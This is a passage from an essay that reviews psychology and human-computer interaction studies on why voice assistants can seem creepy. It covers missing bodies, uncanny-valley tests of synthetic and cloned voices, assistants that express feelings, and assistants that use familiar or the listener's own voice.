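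The reviewer's suspicion doesn't show that people who hear a voice from a box will imagine a person to go with it, because he was working from Windisch's book and may never have heard the machine. He also had a better reason to be suspicious, since Windisch had just admitted that the chess player was a trick. Unlike someone who hears a laugh in an empty kitchen, people who attended a demonstration could see Kempelen operating the box, and they usually knew what they were about to hear because they had chosen the words.

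Kempelen fully explained how his speaking machine worked in a book in 1791. The philosopher Mladen Dolar argues, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Speak*, that the machine remained uncanny no matter how thoroughly people could study it. If he is right, revealing what produces a voice doesn't always end its effect on people, even though it does in *The Wizard of Oz*. His argument is a philosophical interpretation, though, not a report of what audiences felt after reading the book.

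### Why isn't the radio creepy?

The obvious objection to all three arguments is that people also hear radio presenters and telephone callers without seeing their bodies. Radio has been around for a century, yet very few of its millions of listeners find the voices disturbing. A missing body therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make a voice creepy.

The natural reply is that listeners know the newsreader is a person with a body and can picture her at a desk, even though she isn't in the kitchen, whereas Alexa has no such body anywhere.

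This is a fair reply, but it greatly weakens the original claim. It means that people don't need to see a body and are uneasy only because they believe that none exists. That belief can't be enough to cause unease either. Drivers know that nobody is speaking when a satnav uses a synthetic voice, yet most complaints are about the directions rather than the voice. Knowing that there is a person doesn't always reassure people. Viewers found the caller in Langer and König's video creepy even though he is obviously human.

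People know what to expect from radios, telephones and satnavs. A radio can't hear its listeners, a telephone normally picks up speech only during a call, and a satnav only gives directions. A smart speaker might respond at any moment, and it occasionally speaks when nobody has asked it to. The argument about attention therefore holds up fairly well against the objection.

The argument from conflicting cues is weaker, because people are used to hearing human voices from loudspeakers. They are also used to having those voices reply, as when a friend is on speakerphone. The argument works only if the listener also believes that no person is on the other end, and then that belief, rather than the missing body, explains most of the unease.

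Chion noticed that radio was a problem for his idea. He answered that radio can never show the person speaking, so listeners aren't waiting to see a face, whereas a film's camera might reveal one at any moment. This explains why radio doesn't feel like a thriller, but it also seems to imply that a smart speaker shouldn't unsettle people, since it will never show a face either.

### Sixty drawings of a speaker

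The reply about the newsreader holds only if a body people can picture is nearly as good as one they can see. If it is, owners of smart speakers could solve the problem themselves by imagining a body. Carolus and Wienrich, at the University of Würzburg, studied what people come up with when asked to imagine one.

The researchers recruited 60 people, 57 of them students, with an average age of just under 23. Few had much experience with voice assistants. Each sat at a table with either an Amazon Echo Dot or a Google Home Mini, and had half an hour to imagine that the device had a body and draw it with a digital pen. Half used a 2D drawing app and half used a 3D one, which made little difference. Participants could look at the speaker and pick it up, but they could not talk to it or hear its voice.

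Four raters then sorted the drawings. Of the 59 they could classify, 32 showed a human being and 13 a robot, usually a rather humanlike one. Five showed animals, five were abstract, two showed the speaker itself, and two showed some other object. The raters were often unsure, typically putting their confidence between 60 and 80 per cent.

People with an Echo in front of them drew a human slightly more often (18 of 29 drawings) than those with a Google device (14 of 30). The human figures for the Echo were mostly women in warm colours, while the Google drawings tended towards blue. Carolus and Wienrich cautiously attribute this to marketing, since Amazon gave its assistant a woman's name and Google did not. Where a human figure had a readable expression, it was most often happy. The raters never used the available categories for fear, anger, disgust, sadness or surprise.

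Participants then rated what they had drawn. Carolus and Wienrich left the animals out of this comparison and put the remaining drawings into three groups:

| Average rating | Human (32) | Robot (12) | Other (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eeriness, 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 3.43 | 3.33 |
| Humanness, 1 to 5 | 2.91 | 2.07 | 2.17 |
| Trustworthiness, 1 to 7 | 5.35 | 4.83 | 4.67 |
| Positive feelings, 1 to 5 | 3.31 | 3.07 | 3.00 |
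| Negative feelings, 1 to 5 | 1.31 | 1.10 | 1.28 |

Only the difference in humanness was statistically significant and, as expected, drawings of humans looked more human. The groups' eeriness ratings were nearly the same. Participants reported almost no negative feelings about their drawings, even though all three eeriness averages were a little above the midpoint of 3.

The eeriness scores are probably weak evidence. The scale used eight pairs of opposite words, and if they all measured the same thing, people who chose the eerie end of one pair should have tended to do so on the others. Reliability, which measures this consistency, was 0.57, where researchers usually want at least 0.7, and Carolus and Wienrich advise caution. There is also no baseline, because nobody rated the speaker before giving it a body. Finally, the questions were about the drawing, so a student could rate her cartoon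 as harmless and still dislike having an Echo in her bedroom.

Participants rated their creations' personalities favorably on the whole, as conscientious and not at all neurotic. They did not seem to base the assistant on themselves, since their descriptions of their own personalities had little in common with their descriptions of its personality.

For a second study, Carolus and Wienrich showed 97 other students one drawing each from a set of seven and asked what it was, without saying where it came from. About 70 per cent of those shown a human figure identified it correctly, compared with about 96 per cent of those shown a robot. The human likeness was therefore visible to people other than those who drew the pictures. The students then learned that the picture represented a voice assistant and rated its character. They rated the human figures as more practical than the other pictures.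 They also rated them as more agreeable, at 3.11 out of 5 against 2.35 for the plain speaker, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance and only ten people rated the speaker. Carolus and Wienrich reported no eeriness ratings for this study.

They conclude that people using a smart device most likely have a human or humanlike being in mind. This goes too far, because they had told participants to imagine a body, and people told to do that are quite likely to draw a human one. The participants were also looking at a silent object that most of them had rarely or never used, so the friendly women in red and yellow may have come more from advertisements than from hearing Alexa speak.

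### When people have heard the voice

In *Genie in the Bottle* (2020), a University of Waterloo study, ten men and ten women talked to Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri, described each one's personality and looks in an interview, and then built an avatar for it. They found Alexa genuine and caring but a bit ordinary, and pictured a woman of average height or shorter, older than the other two, with dark wavy hair and dull clothes. They imagined Google Assistant as taller and fairer, in either a hoodie or a business suit.

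The Waterloo participants pictured Siri as the youngest and best dressed of the three assistants, but mostly described its manner as disingenuous and cunning, so an imagined body is not necessarily comforting. They had listened to all three assistants and distrusted one, whereas the Würzburg students, who heard nothing, gave almost all their assistants good characters. The Waterloo participants described bodies only when the researchers asked them to, and the university's account mentions no measure of creepiness. The researchers' main worry was that people would tell such characters too much.

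Pradhan, Findlater and Lazar (2019), in *"Phantom Friend" or "Just a Box with Information"*, put Echo Dots in the homes of seven people aged 65 to 83 who had never used a voice assistant and rarely used computers. All but one lived alone. Over three weeks, the researchers interviewed each person four times, collected short daily reports by automated phone call, and checked the record of their commands.

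The researchers wanted to know when people treat Alexa as a person and when they treat it as a thing. The same people did both, sometimes almost at the same time. One woman said Alexa was just an object when it was idle, but she could think of it as a person when it answered her. Pronouns were a poor guide to how people saw Alexa. All seven participants called it "she" at some point, but one, who also called Alexa a phantom friend, explained that she used the pronoun because saying the name would wake the device.

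This participant imagined a body for Alexa without being prompted. She said that when Alexa talked, she didn't see a box, and it was as if somebody were standing there. She missed her family and friends badly and put their faces to the voice, wondering what it would be like if her daughter-in-law were sitting there talking to her. Another participant wished for a male voice as well, so that she could have a second friend.

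These participants don't seem to have been troubled by Alexa's lack of a body. One woman could talk to it while she walked around the house, which made it seem more like a person and less like a thing. The voice from everywhere that Chion describes was apparently company for her. Poor conversation spoiled the effect. One man first spoke of Alexa as a companion but later called it "a good object to have", because its chat feature kept asking questions and didn't respond to what he said. Another participant came to feel that the feature was there mainly to record her.

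The study had only seven participants, and they had particular reasons to welcome a voice. Pradhan and colleagues link the participants' personal feelings about Alexa partly to loneliness. The researchers had also chosen to analyse companionship, so they may have missed signs of unease. The participants had agreed to take part, had training, and could ring the researchers if something went wrong, so they had more help than an owner who hears a strange laugh at night.

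### Do imagined bodies fill the gap?

Together, the three studies suggest that people can easily picture a body for an assistant, usually a pleasant one. They don't show that people commonly do this unasked, or that those who do are less creeped out. People might even picture a kindly face because they already like the voice. The participant who thought of her daughter-in-law was enjoying the conversation before she pictured a face.

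Picturing the assistant as a smiling woman in yellow also doesn't help an owner know whether the microphone is on. And if the speaker laughs in the night, an owner who usually pictures somebody standing in the room may be more unsettled than one who pictures a small round device.

### Taking away only the body

To find out whether a voice is creepy because it has no body, researchers would have to change only what people see. Everyone would hear the same voice from the same spot in a room, giving the same answers to the same questions and laughing once for no reason. One group would see only a thin curtain with the loudspeaker behind it, a second would see the loudspeaker, a third would see a robot whose mouth moves with the words, and a fourth would see the same robot with its mouth shut. The fourth group would help show whether any body makes the voice less creepy or only one that seems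 to produce it. Afterwards, everyone would fill in a scale that asks only about feelings, such as the one Raff and colleagues wrote.

The curtain helps test two of the arguments against each other. If conflicting cues are the problem, hiding the loudspeaker should reduce unease a little, since the listener no longer sees an object that clashes with the voice. If Chion is right, hiding it should increase unease. To test the argument about attention, the researchers could add a light that shows when the system is listening and see whether it reduces unease as much as the moving mouth does. They could also tell half of each group that a human operator is speaking. If the reply about the radio is correct, those people should be less uneasy whatever they see.

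None of the work described so far comes very close to this. Carolus and Wienrich's participants heard no voice, and the Waterloo and Pradhan teams did not vary what people saw. Raff and colleagues compared a visible speaker with a system hidden in the walls, but their participants only read about them. Experiments that give an assistant a robotic or on-screen body come closer if the voice and behaviour stay the same. It is unclear whether anyone has run the strict version and measured creepiness.

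## Are voices that sound more human creepier?

Mori wrote about how robots look and move, but later writers have also applied the uncanny valley to voices. *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?*, a systematic review from 2025, describes unease at machines that sound almost human and reports in the same passage that people prefer machines with more natural voices. Both statements can be true only if the preference reverses when a voice is close to human.

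### What a valley would sound like

Suppose researchers played people twenty voices, ranging from an early speech chip to a recording of an actress, and asked how eerie each one was without showing them anything. If Mori's curve holds for voices, the eeriness ratings should fall at first as the voices become less mechanical, then jump for the voices that are almost human, and drop to their lowest for the actress. If the ratings fell steadily instead, the hypothesis would be wrong for voices, provided that some of the twenty sounded almost human. A set without almost-human voices can't test the hypothesis, because it leaves out the range where the ratings should jump.

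If conflicting cues cause unease, however, a real human voice might be the eeriest of all when listeners believe it belongs to a robot, as Schreibelmayr and Mara (2022) point out in *Robot Voices in Daily Life*. This prediction matters more for voice assistants, since nearly everyone who talks to Alexa knows it is a machine.

### Sophia, Watson and a woman

In *The Human Takes It All*, Kühne, Fischer and Zhou (2020) predicted that the more human an artificial voice seemed, the eerier people would find the speaker, an effect similar to the uncanny valley.

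The University of Potsdam team recruited 95 adults for an online survey. Only 20 were native speakers of English, the language of the recordings. Everyone heard three female voices. One came from IBM's Watson speech software, one belonged to Sophia, a humanlike robot that has appeared on television chat shows, and one was a real woman's. Each voice spoke the same five lines, taken from interviews with Sophia. In one, the speaker hopes to get a job as a first step towards taking over the world. Participants thought the study was about first impressions of a person, and nobody told them which voices were artificial.

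Listeners rated eeriness from 1 to 7 by answering one question, "How eerie (creepy) did you find the speaker?" After the team excluded seven people with extreme ratings, the woman's voice averaged 1.89, Watson's 3.77 and Sophia's 3.79. Listeners also liked the woman's voice far more, giving it 5.58 out of 7, compared with 3.16 for Watson's and 3.02 for Sophia's.

These averages are a weak test of the uncanny valley, because neither artificial voice sounded almost human to listeners, and that is where the valley should appear. Listeners rated how human each voice sounded, again out of 7, giving Watson 2.72, Sophia 3.00 and the woman 6.51.

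Kühne and colleagues therefore compared different listeners' ratings of the same voice. People who thought Sophia's voice sounded more human tended to find the speaker less eerie, and each extra point of human-likeness went with a drop of about two thirds of a point in eeriness. The result for Watson was nearly identical. This is the opposite of what the team had predicted, but it doesn't show that a more human voice would have seemed less eerie. A listener who disliked Watson might have rated it both less human and more eerie. Kühne and colleagues warn that they found only correlations, and that three voices can't settle whether an uncanny valley exists.

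How human a voice sounded did not help predict how much people liked it once the team accounted for how pleasant and trustworthy it sounded. Men rated Watson as eerier than women did (4.26 against 3.52). People's attitudes to robots were not clearly linked to their ratings of any voice.

### Hearing a body

The team also asked listeners why they found each voice pleasant or unpleasant, natural or unnatural, human or not. Many complained about the rhythm and tone. One said it was like hearing a toaster speak, and another thought Watson sounded like someone reading aloud without really understanding the words.

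Listeners also commented on the speaker's body, though they had only a sound clip. They said they could easily picture the woman because they heard her breathe, smile or open her mouth before a sentence. The artificial voices reminded them of announcements at a station or an airport. One listener wondered whether the speaker ever had to breathe, since the whole clip sounded like one long word.

Radio listeners may not need to reason that a newsreader has a body, because they can hear her breath and the sounds of her mouth. Watson's voice gave listeners much less evidence of a body. One unseen voice can therefore seem more bodiless than another, and sound alone might make a smart speaker seem less formless.

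But people made these comments in response to questions about pleasantness and realism that didn't mention eeriness. The comments explain why Watson seemed artificial. It's plausible that people found it creepy for the same reason, but that is a guess.

### Five voices for one robot

Schreibelmayr and Mara, at the Johannes Kepler University in Linz, used more voices and did tell participants that the voice they heard belonged to a new service robot, which nobody saw. In a computer lab, each participant listened through good headphones to one of five female voices reading the same German text about the history and workings of robots. The recording lasted two minutes and 20 seconds, whereas Kühne's clips averaged under six seconds. The analysis covered 163 people, about two thirds of them students.

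One of the "robots" was really a professional speaker, whose breaths the researchers had edited out. Two were ordinary synthetic voices, one from Amazon and an older one from Microsoft. The last two were distorted copies of the Amazon voice, one with a metallic echo and the other raised to the pitch of a cartoon character. The ratings below run from 1 to 5.

| Voice | Human-likeness | Eeriness | Pleasantness |
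|---|---|---|---|
| Real woman | 3.85 | 2.14 | 4.06 |
| Amazon | 2.19 | 2.41 | 3.15 |
| Microsoft | 1.99 | 2.82 | 2.64 |
| Amazon, cartoon pitch | 1.65 | 3.32 | 1.90 |
| Amazon, metallic echo | 1.52 | 3.45 | 2.16 |

Average eeriness fell with each step toward a more human voice, although the difference was statistically significant for only five of the ten pairs of voices. Schreibelmayr and Mara cite smaller studies with similar results. In one, 25 listeners rated 13 synthetic male voices, and the more human a voice sounded, the better they liked it.

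The result doesn't fit well with the idea that conflicting cues cause unease. People who heard a real woman and had just been told she was a robot should have felt the conflict most, yet they gave the lowest eeriness ratings. They may not have believed she was a robot, in which case they would have felt no conflict. A few told the researchers afterwards that they hadn't believed it, and others may have had doubts they didn't mention.

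The two distorted voices also complicate the comparison. They were less human than the others, but the distortion itself may have made them eerie, since films often give sinister robots a metallic echo. Without those two, eeriness still falls as the voices become more human, but only from 2.82 to 2.14.

Schreibelmayr and Mara suspect that none of the voices they tested reached the uncanny valley. On their reading of Mori's graph, affinity peaks at about 70 per cent of full human likeness and is lowest at about 85 per cent. The real woman's rating of 3.85 is about 71 per cent of the way from 1 to 5, which would put her near the peak, before the drop. The Amazon voice is about 30 per cent of the way along.

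This defence makes the hypothesis very hard to disprove. A recording of a woman is human whatever people call it, and if her voice doesn't belong on the far side of the uncanny valley, it is hard to think of one that would. Her rating may have suffered because she never seemed to breathe, or because people were reluctant to call a "robot" human, as Schreibelmayr and Mara suggest. A better reason for caution is that the experiment didn't include an almost-human voice, which would fall between hers and the Amazon voice.

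### What the robot is for, and who is listening

Participants also rated how acceptable they found the robot in six kinds of work. Across all five voices, they were most comfortable with it giving information and directions (4.07 out of 5) and handling business and finance (3.46). They were reluctant to have it work in care (1.98) or as a companion (1.68).

People who found the voice they heard more human accepted the robot more readily in every setting. The correlation was weakest for information and navigation, at 0.22, and strongest for care, at 0.39. Schreibelmayr and Mara add that the more realistic voices also sounded more female, and that people may think of caring as women's work, so realism may not fully explain the result. The ratings also measure acceptance rather than eeriness, and a person can object to a robot companion because it would be a poor substitute for a friend without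 finding it eerie.

The researchers had predicted that anxious people and people who dislike ambiguity would react worse to a humanlike voice, but neither trait changed the link between human-likeness and eeriness. That is mildly surprising if creepiness comes from ambiguity, though the researchers had removed much of the ambiguity by announcing at the start that the speaker was a robot. People who were more open to new experiences were somewhat readier to accept the real woman's voice, but this effect only just reached statistical significance. Owners of voice assistants were no more accepting than anyone else.

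Finally, participants named the robot and described how they imagined it. Those who heard the woman or the undistorted Amazon voice were the most likely to choose ordinary human names, such as Julia, over names like T380. They also imagined a more human body. One of them pictured a young woman with light skin and blue eyes, and added the word "cold", while a listener to one of the other voices pictured a round white disc.

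This fits what Kühne's participants said about picturing the speaker, and it adds to the Würzburg drawings, which people made without hearing anything. The voices that made people imagine a human body were also the least eerie. The imagined body may not have made them less eerie, though, since a pleasant, natural voice could have produced both results.

### Voices that pass for human

Both experiments used synthetic voices that are old by current standards. Kühne's team collected its ratings in 2018 and early 2019, and the better of the two synthetic voices in the Linz experiment dates from 2017. Newer software produces the almost-human voices that those experiments lacked.

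Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, tested whether artificial voices had become more convincing than real ones, as some artificial photographs of faces have. They took recordings of 40 people and used ElevenLabs software to make two artificial voices for each person. One was a new voice meant to match the person's sex and accent, and the other was a clone made from about four minutes of the person's speech. Each voice read one sentence, such as a description of a rainbow.

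In the first experiment, 50 listeners in Britain judged the real voices and the newly invented ones. They called the real voices human 81 per cent of the time and the invented ones 41 per cent. Another 50 judged the real voices and the clones, and called the real voices human 62 per cent of the time and the clones 58 per cent. A further 50 heard all three kinds, and called the real voices human 72 per cent of the time, the clones 70 per cent and the invented voices 39 per cent. Listeners found the clones about as convincing as the real voices, but not more so.

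A separate study found people only a little better at spotting artificial voices. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, report that listeners correctly identified a voice as artificial about 60 per cent of the time. (How people react to a clone of someone they know is another matter.)

Listeners in Lavan's study rated the invented voices slightly more trustworthy than the real ones, at 57.9 out of 100 against 53.8, and much more dominant, at 58.1 against 40.4. If there is an uncanny valley for voices, these invented voices are good candidates for the bottom of it, because they fooled people around two times in five but were still clearly less convincing than a real person.

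This result would be surprising if people found the voices creepy, but it is far from a test of whether they do. Lavan and colleagues did not ask about eeriness, and people can trust a voice they find odd. Listeners also rated the voices for trust before they knew that any were artificial, so many may have assumed they were hearing human strangers.

The first two experiments used the same recordings of real people, but listeners called them human 81 per cent of the time in one and 62 per cent in the other. Hearing the recordings beside good clones seems to have made listeners doubt that the real voices were human. How human a voice sounds therefore depends partly on the voices around it. This makes it hard to plot voices on Mori's graph, because a valley measured with one set of recordings might shift or disappear with another.

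If nobody can distinguish a cloned voice from a person's, its sound can hardly be what makes it eerie. If it still unsettles people, the cause must be something they know or something the voice does. Schreibelmayr and Mara suggest testing the effect of knowledge by letting people enjoy a lifelike voice and only then revealing that it was a robot. They suspect that people might feel tricked or uneasy when they find out. Alexa owners, by contrast, know from the start that the voice belongs to a machine.

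### Whispers, pauses and misplaced feelings

Lavan's team removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from all its recordings, both real and artificial. This made the comparison fair, but it left out much of what a voice does in conversation. The way a machine speaks is also separate from how real it sounds. For example, the Echo's laugh in 2018 would have been just as startling, perhaps more so, if Amazon had recorded an actress.

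Any voice can whisper, laugh or pause, and each can be welcome in one setting and disturbing in another. Phinnemore's team had its creepy assistant whisper "is that okay" after a mistake, but a whisper would be considerate from a speaker beside a sleeping baby. Kühne's listeners enjoyed the woman's breathing, whereas a family unplugged all their devices after Alexa+ breathed between numbers while counting to 40 at bedtime. A breath before a sentence shows that somebody is about to speak, but that doesn't explain why a machine without lungs would breathe partway through a count.

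Pauses work in much the same way, and probably help only where a person would pause. Kühne's listeners praised natural pauses in the woman's speech and complained of odd ones in the artificial voices. Some also found the artificial voices too smooth or too perfect. In an analysis of Facebook comments cited by Kühne and colleagues, listeners to weather forecasts with synthetic voices asked for humanlike mistakes.

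Kühne's listeners made their sharpest remarks about emotion. Several felt it was missing, and one said a joke needed a more playful voice. Others disliked attempts to express it. In one line, the speaker praised British architecture and the people at a London technology event. One listener reported getting "uncomfortable when a computer voice wants to tell me it 'loved'" something, and another didn't believe that the speaker had truly loved the buildings. The speaker came across as insincere because the tone didn't match the warmth of the words.

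Kühne and colleagues attribute this to listeners' expectations. Nobody had told the listeners which speakers were machines, so they judged all three by the standards of human conversation, where it is strange to announce a love of architecture in a flat voice. The team thinks listeners might have been more forgiving if they had known. That seems right for flatness, which most people expect from a machine, but less obviously so for the listener who was uncomfortable because a computer was claiming to love something.

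None of these studies isolates manner of speaking as a cause of creepiness. Kühne's artificial voices differed from the woman's in tone, rhythm and realism, and the listeners' comments don't show which difference mattered. Phinnemore's whispering assistant also gave dangerous advice. A fair test would change only the delivery and keep the speaker, the words and the realism of the voice the same. For example, people could hear either a well-timed or a badly timed laugh from the same speaker.

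### Dessa laughs in the middle of a sentence

In October 2026 Block, the company behind Cash App, presented Dessa, a voice model whose appeal is largely in how it talks. Dessa is full-duplex, like GPT-Live, but Block trained it only on recordings of human conversation, without any text. According to *Dessa*, Block's web page introducing it, the model chooses what to say, when to say it and how, including its own voice and personality.

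Block's page has recordings of people talking to Dessa. In one, Dessa laughs mid-sentence, at the moment something is funny, whereas Block says other models wait for their turn and then laugh on cue. In another, a speaker can't remember the title of a film, and Dessa finishes the sentence. In a third, the speaker reveals an anniversary surprise, and Dessa gasps "oh my god" under its breath and answers in what sounds like tearful gratitude.

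If creepiness comes from uncertainty, a laugh like Dessa's should be less creepy than Alexa's, even though it sounds more human, because the listener has just heard the joke and knows what caused the laugh. But a model that decides when to laugh will presumably misjudge some moments, and a warm, breathy giggle during a story about a funeral could be worse than a mechanical one. At least one horror writer had the same thought about Alexa, and made the second laugh frightening by giving it breath.

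The recordings can't show how often that happens. Croucher (2026), in *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone*, notes that the demonstrations are hand-picked and that Dessa is only a research preview. Early reactions aren't evidence of unease either. The News International's *Jack Dorsey’s Block launches Dessa AI voice model, but users aren’t happy* (2026) describes a mixed response in which some people loved the technology, although its headline suggests a general dislike.

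Croucher argues that listeners could once tell instantly from a robotic voice that nobody was there, and that Dessa removes this clue. He is mostly worried about fraud, but his point also bears on creepiness. A person who answers the phone and can't tell whether the caller is human has one more thing to be uncertain about, so on this view the stiff old voices were reassuring.

The ratings from Potsdam suggest otherwise. Kühne's listeners rated the speakers of two voices with plenty of robotic clues almost two points eerier than the woman. Such clues help people who want to know whether they are talking to a machine, but they don't necessarily make the voice more pleasant. Someone who asks a smart speaker in the kitchen for a recipe already knows it is a machine, so Croucher's argument applies best to strangers on the telephone.

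### A speaker with feelings

Dessa's tearful thanks sound human, and they also suggest that something feels grateful. An assistant with a flat voice can also seem to have feelings if it says that it missed its owner.

The psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner proposed in 2012 that humanlike machines are uncanny because they seem to have feelings. They found that a machine that seemed to feel (experience) unnerved people more than one that seemed to plan and act (agency). Their explanation is that people expect a computer to do things like plan a route, but think only living things can have feelings, such as being afraid of the dark.

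Gray and Wegner's idea, unlike Mori's, concerns what people believe about the machine's mind. A voice could sound entirely human without being uncanny, as long as nobody suspected the machine of feeling anything, and an ugly mechanical voice could be very uncanny if it seemed to suffer.

Taylor, Weiss and Marshall (2020) tested the idea by asking 115 adults to read a description of an imaginary future smart speaker and rate how uncanny it was. The description came in four versions, in which the speaker had agency, experience, both or neither. The version with both was new, and it matters because most beings that people credit with feelings, such as dogs and children, can also act on those feelings.

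As Gray and Wegner would predict, people found the speaker that could only feel significantly more uncanny than the one that could neither feel nor plan and act, and also more uncanny than the one that could only plan and act. The speaker that could do both was significantly more uncanny than the one that could do neither, but the difference between it and the one that could only plan and act only approached statistical significance. If feeling is what unnerves people, adding it to a speaker that can already plan and act should have made a clear difference. The experiment may have been too small to detect one, since it had 115 people in four groups, or about 29 in each if the groups were equal.

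The results suggest that unease can arise without any sound, since the speaker was only described in writing. For the same reason, the experiment can't show how much a real assistant's talk of feelings would disturb anyone. The description presented the speaker's feelings as a fact, while an owner who hears Alexa say it is happy may assume that somebody at Amazon wrote the line. One of Kühne's listeners took roughly this attitude when a voice said it never got upset or tired, writing "Who cares" on the grounds that robots aren't supposed to.

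There is also some evidence that people treat a machine better when they see it as emotional. Łukasik and Gut (2025), in *From robots to chatbots*, describe an experiment with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Participants read that their artificial opponent was either emotional or rational. They made more generous offers when they saw it as emotional and acting with intention, and they also rated it as fairer.

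This contradicts Taylor and colleagues less than it seems to. People may make generous offers to an emotional opponent out of prudence, because an opponent with feelings might reject a low offer out of spite. People are also often careful with someone who makes them nervous. The game measured generosity and fairness, and a player can show both while feeling unnerved.

An assistant's makers can easily apply the distinction between planning and feeling to what it says. "I've added milk to your list" implies only agency, while "I was worried you'd run out of milk" implies experience. If Gray and Wegner are right, the second sentence is more likely to seem creepy, however natural the voice. A lifelike voice may still add to the effect, since a sob is more convincing than a line of text. Taylor's experiment used no audio, so it didn't test this.

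### Has anyone found the valley?

No, the most human voice was the least eerie in the two experiments that asked people how eerie they found voices heard alone, and eeriness did not rise at any point as the voices became more human. This is good evidence against the simple claim that sounding more human makes a voice creepier, but weaker evidence against an uncanny valley, because the artificial voices in the Potsdam and Linz experiments were too crude to reach one. Lavan and colleagues made voices that were good enough, but they studied other questions.

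Lavan and colleagues have published their recordings, so researchers could easily test whether voices that sound more human are creepier by playing them to new listeners and asking how creepy each one is. The recordings include clones that passed for human more than half the time, invented voices that usually did not, and some clones that listeners found more real than the person they were copied from.

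So far, there is little support for applying Mori's advice to make machines only moderately humanlike to voices. A company that gave its assistant a tinny voice to put people at ease would probably make them more uneasy. There may be other good reasons to use a machine-like voice, such as making the assistant harder to pass off as a person, but the listeners in these studies did not find such voices comforting.

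## Does it matter whose voice the assistant uses?

The listeners in Potsdam and Linz heard strangers' voices. An owner who finds Alexa's usual voice creepy might feel better, or much worse, if it sounded like her sister, and software can now clone a voice from a few seconds of speech. Researchers have tested voices that users choose, copies of the listener's own voice, and the voices of friends, lecturers and internet personalities, but they mostly measured liking, trust or persuasion. Two small studies measured eeriness, and their results differed. In one, people found recordings less eerie the more they resembled their own voices, while people in the other found an assistant eerier when it spoke like a friend or relative.

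### Two ways it could go

Recognising a voice removes some of the uncertainty that makes a strange one unsettling. A woman who knows how her sister sounds when joking, annoyed or half asleep will be less surprised by what she hears. Hearing a familiar person can also be soothing in itself. *KinVoice*, a Prototypes for Humanity web page about a system that gives Alexa the voices of friends and relatives, suggests that familiarity could help in another way. It argues that unfamiliar voices keep people from finding ordinary assistants persuasive or credible.

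Trust might also carry over from the person to the machine. Psychologists call it transference when someone new reminds you of a person who matters to you and you start to treat the newcomer a little like that person. If this also happens with machines, an owner who trusts her sister might trust a speaker that sounds like her sister, even though she knows her sister has nothing to do with it.

But a familiar voice also draws attention to someone who isn't there. If Alexa speaks in the voice of its owner's sister, the owner knows that her sister is somewhere else, whereas Alexa's usual voice doesn't make people wonder where the speaker is. The owner will also notice mistakes that a stranger would miss, such as stress on the wrong word. She may also wonder who recorded her sister, whether her sister agreed, and what else the company might make that voice say.

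Phinnemore's team seems to have had something like this in mind when writing its stories about Emery, a fictional assistant that signs off with a saying only the owner's parent uses. According to McAndrew and Koehnke's theory, a familiar voice should help when it settles more doubts than it raises. An assistant that laughs at three in the morning would probably be no less creepy if it used a sister's voice.

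### Voices that users choose

Letting people pick a voice from a menu is the easiest remedy to offer. The voice may still be a stranger's, but the user has some control over it, and lack of control was one of the seven complaints in the questionnaire from Phinnemore's team.

*Busting the one-voice-fits-all myth* (Snyder, Mendu and colleagues, 2023) examined how 401 people responded to assistants whose personality resembled their own or that they could customise themselves. People who could not customise the assistant preferred an extroverted voice. According to the New Jersey Institute of Technology, which led the research with Penn State, people enjoyed an assistant more when its personality was like theirs.

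They were also more critical of what it told them. The researchers had the assistants give misinformation about COVID-19. Among participants who had earlier decided against vaccination, as many as 38 per cent changed their minds, and many of them came to favour the vaccine after hearing false claims from an assistant that resembled them or that they had customised. It is odd that people moved away from the position of an assistant they liked. Perhaps they felt comfortable enough to argue with it, or perhaps the claims were simply bad. Either way, the result suggests that people can enjoy an assistant without believing it, so we can learn little about trust, and even less about creepiness, from a study that finds more enjoyment.

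Older studies also suggest that people prefer an assistant whose personality matches their own. *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026) reviews several of them. In one from 2019, drivers liked and trusted an in-car assistant more when its personality matched theirs, and less when it clashed. In another, from 2000, Clifford Nass and Kwan Min Lee, who were also interested in liking and trust, found that people were drawn to computer-generated speech that seemed to share their personality, even when personality had nothing to do with what the voice was saying.

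There is very little evidence about whether male or female voices are creepier. Kühne's three voices and the five in the Linz experiment were all female, so neither experiment could compare the two. Research on other reactions, such as acceptance and persuasion, gives no simple answer, and a more persuasive voice isn't necessarily less creepy. *Your Robot, My Voice* (Kuch, Heisler and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2012 experiment in which people accepted a robot more readily, and felt closer to it, when its voice was of their own gender. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher at the University of Cincinnati, points to research that finds male voices more persuasive in a number of settings. She told Nautilus, in *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026), that the effect might depend on whether people see the product as masculine or feminine.

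### Why recordings of yourself sound wrong

Many people dislike hearing recordings of their own voice, although it is the voice most familiar to them and so ought to be reassuring. When you speak, sound reaches your ears through the air and also through your skull and the soft tissue around it. A microphone picks up only the sound in the air. Other people hear only that sound too, so they recognise a recording of you at once, but to you it sounds incomplete.

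An assistant that used its owner's voice would need a different correction for each person to sound right to them. People often say that their voice sounds lower and richer in their heads than in recordings, which suggests boosting a recording's low notes. Kimura and Yotsumoto (2018), in *Auditory traits of "own voice"*, tested this kind of correction with ten students in Tokyo. Each student heard pairs of recordings and chose the one that sounded more like the voice they hear when they speak. Some recordings were unaltered, some had passed through one of three filters from earlier research, and the students had adjusted the rest themselves. Two students picked the unaltered recording as the most like their own voice. The other eight picked an altered one, but they didn't agree on which, and only two of them picked the version they had adjusted themselves. Most students' choices were fairly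 stable from one day to the next.

In a second experiment, students mouthed the words while they listened, to test whether recordings sound wrong partly because the listener's mouth is still. Mouthing the words made no clear difference.

Kimura and Yotsumoto also thought that a recording of oneself might fall into an uncanny valley, because it is so close to one's own voice. They played twelve students the same kinds of recordings and had them rate each on a nine-point scale for how much it sounded like their own voice, how familiar it was and how eerie it was. There was no uncanny valley, as eeriness fell steadily the more the recordings sounded like the students' own voices. The correlation between sounding like oneself and not being eerie was about 0.80.

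This is direct evidence about eeriness, but there isn't much of it. Twelve students heard single Japanese words, each less than a second long and taken from their own recordings. The least familiar version was therefore a filtered copy of the student's own voice, and the filter may have made it eerie, as the metallic echo may have in Linz. The students also never heard a machine say something they had not said, which is what an assistant with their voice would do.

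### Where you stop sounding like you

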